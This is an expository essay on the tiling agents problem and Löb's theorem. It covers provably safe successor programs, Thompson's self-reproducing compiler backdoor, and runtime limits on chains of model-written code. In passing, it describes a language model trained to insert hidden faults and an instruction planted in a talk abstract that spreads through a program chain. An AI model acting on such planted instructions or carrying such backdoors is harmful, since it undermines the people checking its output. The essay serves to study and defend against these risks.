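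A formal proof can cover every action a successor might take, so it allows reasoning about the successor without predicting each action. Fallenstein and Soares doubt that real agents would rely entirely on proofs but consider them the best formal model available.

cousin_it's forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* simplifies the problem. Someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. A program is a *winner* if it says yes to the chocolate and so does every program in every chain of successors that starts from it. Any other program is a *loser*. For the organiser, saying yes to chocolate could stand for continuing to reject timetables with clashes.

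The programs may consult an oracle that tells them whether Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves a given statement. The oracle removes any question of computing time. Here are five programs that always say yes to the chocolate, with names added for convenience:

| Program | Accepts Y if | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refuser | never | wins, but can't be replaced |
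| Copier | Y has the same source code | wins, but rejects a copy with one changed comment |
| Prover | PA proves that Y is a winner | wins, but rejects itself |
| Implier | PA proves "if Implier is a winner, so is Y" | accepts losers |
| Counter | PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than Counter | wins and accepts itself |

### Why Prover rejects itself

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb showed that T proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ. T therefore can't prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, though it seems reasonable to want this, since it would mean that T's proofs can be relied on.

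*Proof.* Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Statements of arithmetic can refer to their own text, as quines do, so there is a statement ψ for which T proves

$$\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi).$$

1. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ. T can establish this fact about itself, so it proves □ψ → □(□ψ → φ).
2. Proofs can be joined together, so T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. If T proves something, T can also prove that it does. So T proves □ψ → □□ψ, and therefore □ψ → □φ.
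4. Combining this with □φ → φ gives □ψ → φ.
5. That is the statement equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
6. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, T proves φ. ∎

Now let P be Prover, let T be PA, and let W(Y) mean that Y is a winner. Since P always says yes to the chocolate, it is a winner exactly when every program it accepts is a winner:

$$W(P) \leftrightarrow \text{for every } Y,\; \Box W(Y) \rightarrow W(Y).$$

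Prover accepts itself only if PA proves W(P), and PA would then prove the right-hand side for every Y. For a program N that refuses chocolate, PA would prove □W(N) → W(N), and so, by Löb's theorem, that N is a winner. But PA also proves that N is a loser, because the refusal can be derived from N's code. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove W(P), and Prover rejects itself and every copy of itself. Yet Prover is a winner if everything PA proves about winners is true. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

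Implier is designed to take advantage of Löb's theorem. It accepts itself, because its test is trivial when Y is Implier, but it also accepts N. Suppose PA proves "if Implier is a winner, so is N". Then Implier accepts N, which makes Implier a loser, so the statement is true because its first half is false. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the statement itself, and Implier accepts N.

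Counter avoids this by starting from a fact that depends on no proof. Losing in one step means refusing the chocolate, losing in two means accepting a program that refuses it, and so on. Counter's code ensures it can't lose in one step. If PA's proofs are right, no successor it accepts can lose in one step either, so Counter can't lose in two steps. Then its successors can't lose in two, and the argument continues for any number of steps. The steps have to count hand-overs, not computing time, because otherwise, as one reader's example suggests, a program could run Counter to the end, refuse the chocolate, and still pass.

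### Other ways out

*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) changes what the program has to prove. Let C(X) mean that X says yes to the chocolate. The post calls X good if C(X) holds and, whenever X accepts a successor, a proof exists that the successor is good in the same sense:

$$G(X) \leftrightarrow C(X) \wedge \text{for every } Y,\; (X \text{ accepts } Y \rightarrow \Box G(Y)).$$

Suppose a program says yes to the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □G(Y) holds. The condition on its successors is then "if □G(Y), then □G(Y)", so the theory easily proves that the program is good, and the program accepts itself. The theory only has to prove that each successor will come with a proof. A person who trusts the theory has to take the last step, from having a proof to being safe.

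The post calls this solution brittle and says the idea is at least 13 years old. One weakness is that the program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists, although that successor seems harmless.

Another approach uses a series of theories. PA can't prove that its own theorems are true, but a stronger theory, PA₁, can include this as an axiom. PA₂ can do the same for PA₁, and so on. A program that reasons in PA₅₀ can approve one that reasons in PA₄₉, so the chain can last for 50 hand-overs before it ends at PA. Herreshoff found an endless series of theories, known as Marcello's Waterfall, in which each theory can still justify relying on the next.

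*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a forum post written after a MIRI workshop, describes a different fault in the Waterfall, called the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose a program must eventually publish the timetable but has no deadline. It can prove that its successor will publish it, so it hands the job over. Each successor does the same, and the timetable is never published. Model polymorphism avoids both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle, but it lets a program rely on copies of itself only for future decisions, not for its current one. The organiser can prevent endless postponement more simply by setting a deadline.

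The post also describes problems that remained open. In the notebook problem, an agent proves a difficult statement, writes it in a notebook, and reads it a week later. The agent can conclude from the note that it once proved the statement, but because of Löb's theorem it can't conclude that the statement is true. In the "AI suicide" problem, an agent with a strict safety rule shuts itself down because it can't prove that it will remain safe.

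A reader of the 2025 post asked in a comment whether high probability could replace proof. If the chance of failure shrinks fast enough from one hand-over to the next, even an endless chain can have a high probability of staying intact. For example, if the chance of failure is 2% at the first hand-over, 1% at the second, and continues to halve after that, the whole chain has about a 96% chance of surviving. The post's author replied that someone would still need a reason to trust the probabilities. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* gives a related result for an agent that is uncertain which action its future self will choose. The error carries over into the final guarantee without growing, but it remains a permanent obstacle unless it shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

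Critics of this work object that people predict their own future decisions well enough without formal proofs. Its defenders reply that a system might modify itself a billion times. Even if each change had only a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong, which is more certainty than ordinary reasoning usually provides, the chance that every change went right would be 37%.

### Where the obstacle does not arise

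The obstacle arises when a program has to prove in advance that anything its successor does based on proofs in the same theory will be safe. The organiser's outer program doesn't have to prove this. It only has to never return a timetable that fails the checker, and its own few lines of code guarantee that, whatever the inner program returns. The guarantee holds after 50 hand-overs, and it would hold even if one of the inner programs reasoned from contradictory axioms.

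Löb's theorem also causes no difficulty when the outer program requires a proof about ordinary code. The Dafny proof for `Largest`, the method that finds the biggest audience, is about a loop that compares numbers. `Largest` doesn't act on proofs, so the statement to prove doesn't mention them. The outer program does act on a proof when it runs the method, but it doesn't have to prove that this is safe, because the people who chose Dafny made that judgement.

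The obstacle returns if the inner program contains a verifier and runs any code that passes. The outer program can prove that the inner program will run only code with a valid proof, since that follows from the inner program's text. But it can't prove in the same theory that all such code will be safe. It can use a stronger theory, or it can wait and check each new program's proof when it arrives. The second option works because a complete proof of one statement establishes that statement without any general principle about proofs. The agent with the notebook could likewise store the proof next to the statement and check it again, if it has the space and time.

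A comment on the open-problems post similarly says that, for every decision, some particular version of the agent should have done the necessary checking itself, instead of relying on another version to have done it.

Nobody can guarantee anything in advance about the programs a language model will write, because nobody has a useful set of axioms from which to derive the model's next completion. Löb's theorem isn't the obstacle, since language models don't choose their text by searching for proofs. The outer program can still check the completion once it exists.

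### Clean source, compromised tool

Checking a program's text is reliable only if the tools that process the text don't change what the program does. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how a compiler could make such changes without leaving a trace in any source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the paper as his Turing Award lecture.

He began with a harmless example. The C compiler is written in C. To add `\v` as the symbol for a vertical tab, a programmer writes the tab's code number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the installed compiler already contains the number. After that, the number exists only in the compiled version.

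An attacker can hide something worse in the same way:

1. Change the compiler's source so that when it compiles `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, it adds code that accepts an extra password.
2. Add a second change, so that when the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes.
3. Compile this source, install the result, and restore the original source.

From then on, compiling the compiler's clean source produces a compromised compiler, which compiles the clean source of `login` into a compromised `login`. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against this.

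Thompson did carry out the attack, according to the notes in *Trusting Trust*. A bug in it made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and someone in another department noticed. That department rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, which accidentally removed the hidden changes. The blog post *Ken Thompson* (2016) mentions later cases of malware in the programming tools Delphi (2009) and Apple's Xcode (2015).

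The post also links to a defence called *diverse double-compiling*, which compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If compilation is repeatable and nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, the final version should match, bit for bit, the one the suspect compiler makes from its own source.

When a language model writes the inner program, the model is one of the tools. Even if the prefix is clean, the model's training can cause it to add a fault in certain circumstances, and reading the prefix won't reveal it. The organiser has one advantage over Thompson's victims, because the model's output is readable source code that the outer program can examine before running it.

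Something like Thompson's second change, the one that reproduces itself, can happen without anyone tampering with the model. If one talk's abstract contains an instruction to copy a certain line into every program, the line may spread through a whole SPELL chain, because each program can pass its own text to the next. The outer program blocks that route if it builds a fresh prefix from its own copy of the task, as the rebuild from assembly did for Unix.

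Comparing two models is harder than comparing two compilers. Two honest models will write different scheduling functions, so comparing their code bit for bit is useless, and models trained on similar data may share a fault. The outer program can instead compare their results or test each timetable against the rules. The 780 pair tests work the same way no matter which model wrote the function. They still depend on the Python interpreter and the hardware, and Thompson warned that a hidden change in a processor's microcode would be almost impossible to detect. But unlike the model's code, those parts stay the same from one hand-over to the next.

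### Limits that every successor inherits

A chain of programs may never end. In LACUNA, the system of typed holes, the code that fills a hole can contain further holes. Zhao and colleagues point out that an accidental endless recursion can look just like a difficult task from outside. Their runtime tracks how deeply the calls are nested and throws an exception when a call exceeds a configurable limit.

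A depth limit alone doesn't control cost, because each program may start several others. If every program starts ten and the limit is three levels, there can be 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 programs below the outer one. The outer program's runtime can prevent this by requiring each program to pay for its successors from its own budget:

```
run(program, budget, permissions, depth):
    when the program requests a successor with budget b and permissions p:
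        refuse if depth is 0
        refuse if b is more than what remains of budget
        refuse if p contains anything not in permissions
        subtract b from budget
        run(successor, b, p, depth - 1)
```

If the organiser starts with $5, an inner program might give $2 to each of two successors and keep $1. The total can't exceed $5 no matter how the chain branches, because money only moves from one program to another. Similarly, if each program's permissions are a subset of its parent's, no program further down can send email unless the outer program allowed it. These guarantees hold without anyone having to predict what the successors will do, as long as the successors can't tamper with the code that enforces them.

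An inner program keeps the permissions of the program around it unless something restricts them. In LACUNA, the code inside a nested hole can use everything visible in the surrounding code, including variables created by earlier model-written code. This gives the model more information for the smaller task, but also access that the task may not need. For example, a program that compares two abstracts doesn't need the speakers' travel records.

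A limit on successors resembles a rule someone named Wei proposed for the chocolate problem. Under this rule, a program accepts Y if PA proves that Y always says yes to the chocolate and that Y accepts only successors the program itself would accept. The first condition prevents an immediate failure, and the second keeps the standard from loosening along the chain. The runtime applies the same idea to money and permissions, and it needs no proof because it can refuse a request when it comes.

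### When successors are supposed to improve

Limits keep a chain from doing too much damage but don't improve its programs. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, ask when a system can keep improving itself without degenerating. They start from John von Neumann's work in the 1940s on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann argued that machines below a critical level of complexity build simpler ones, while machines above it can build others at least as complex as themselves. He connected this threshold with the ability to reproduce, which requires a machine to contain a description of itself as well as its working parts.

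Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose that the corresponding ability in language models is *introspection*, by which they mean simulating one's own operation and using the simulation to choose changes. They construct a program that can do this, using a theorem by Stephen Kleene that guarantees a program can work with its own full text. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, as one would expect from Rice's theorem.

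Their claim about current models is less certain. They find no evidence that any model has complete introspection in their sense, and they offer the threshold as a hypothesis because nobody has a way to measure a model's complexity. They also cite studies in which models stopped improving after a few rounds of self-correction, or got worse when they had no outside feedback. Much of that evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, so it may understate what newer models can do. The evidence is consistent with the Darwin Gödel Machine's reliance on benchmark scores, which are a form of outside feedback.

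When each agent writes the next, a benchmark score may also be the wrong way to choose which agent to build on. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, reports a mismatch between how well a coding agent performs and how much its descendants improve. An agent that fixes many bugs can be a poor starting point for the next agent, so their system rates an agent by its descendants.

A chain of programs that only divides up a task doesn't need to cross von Neumann's threshold, because each program is simpler than the one that requested it. The program that plans the whole timetable may request one that compares all the abstracts, which may request one that compares a single pair. The chain ends when the remaining piece is small enough to need no further program.
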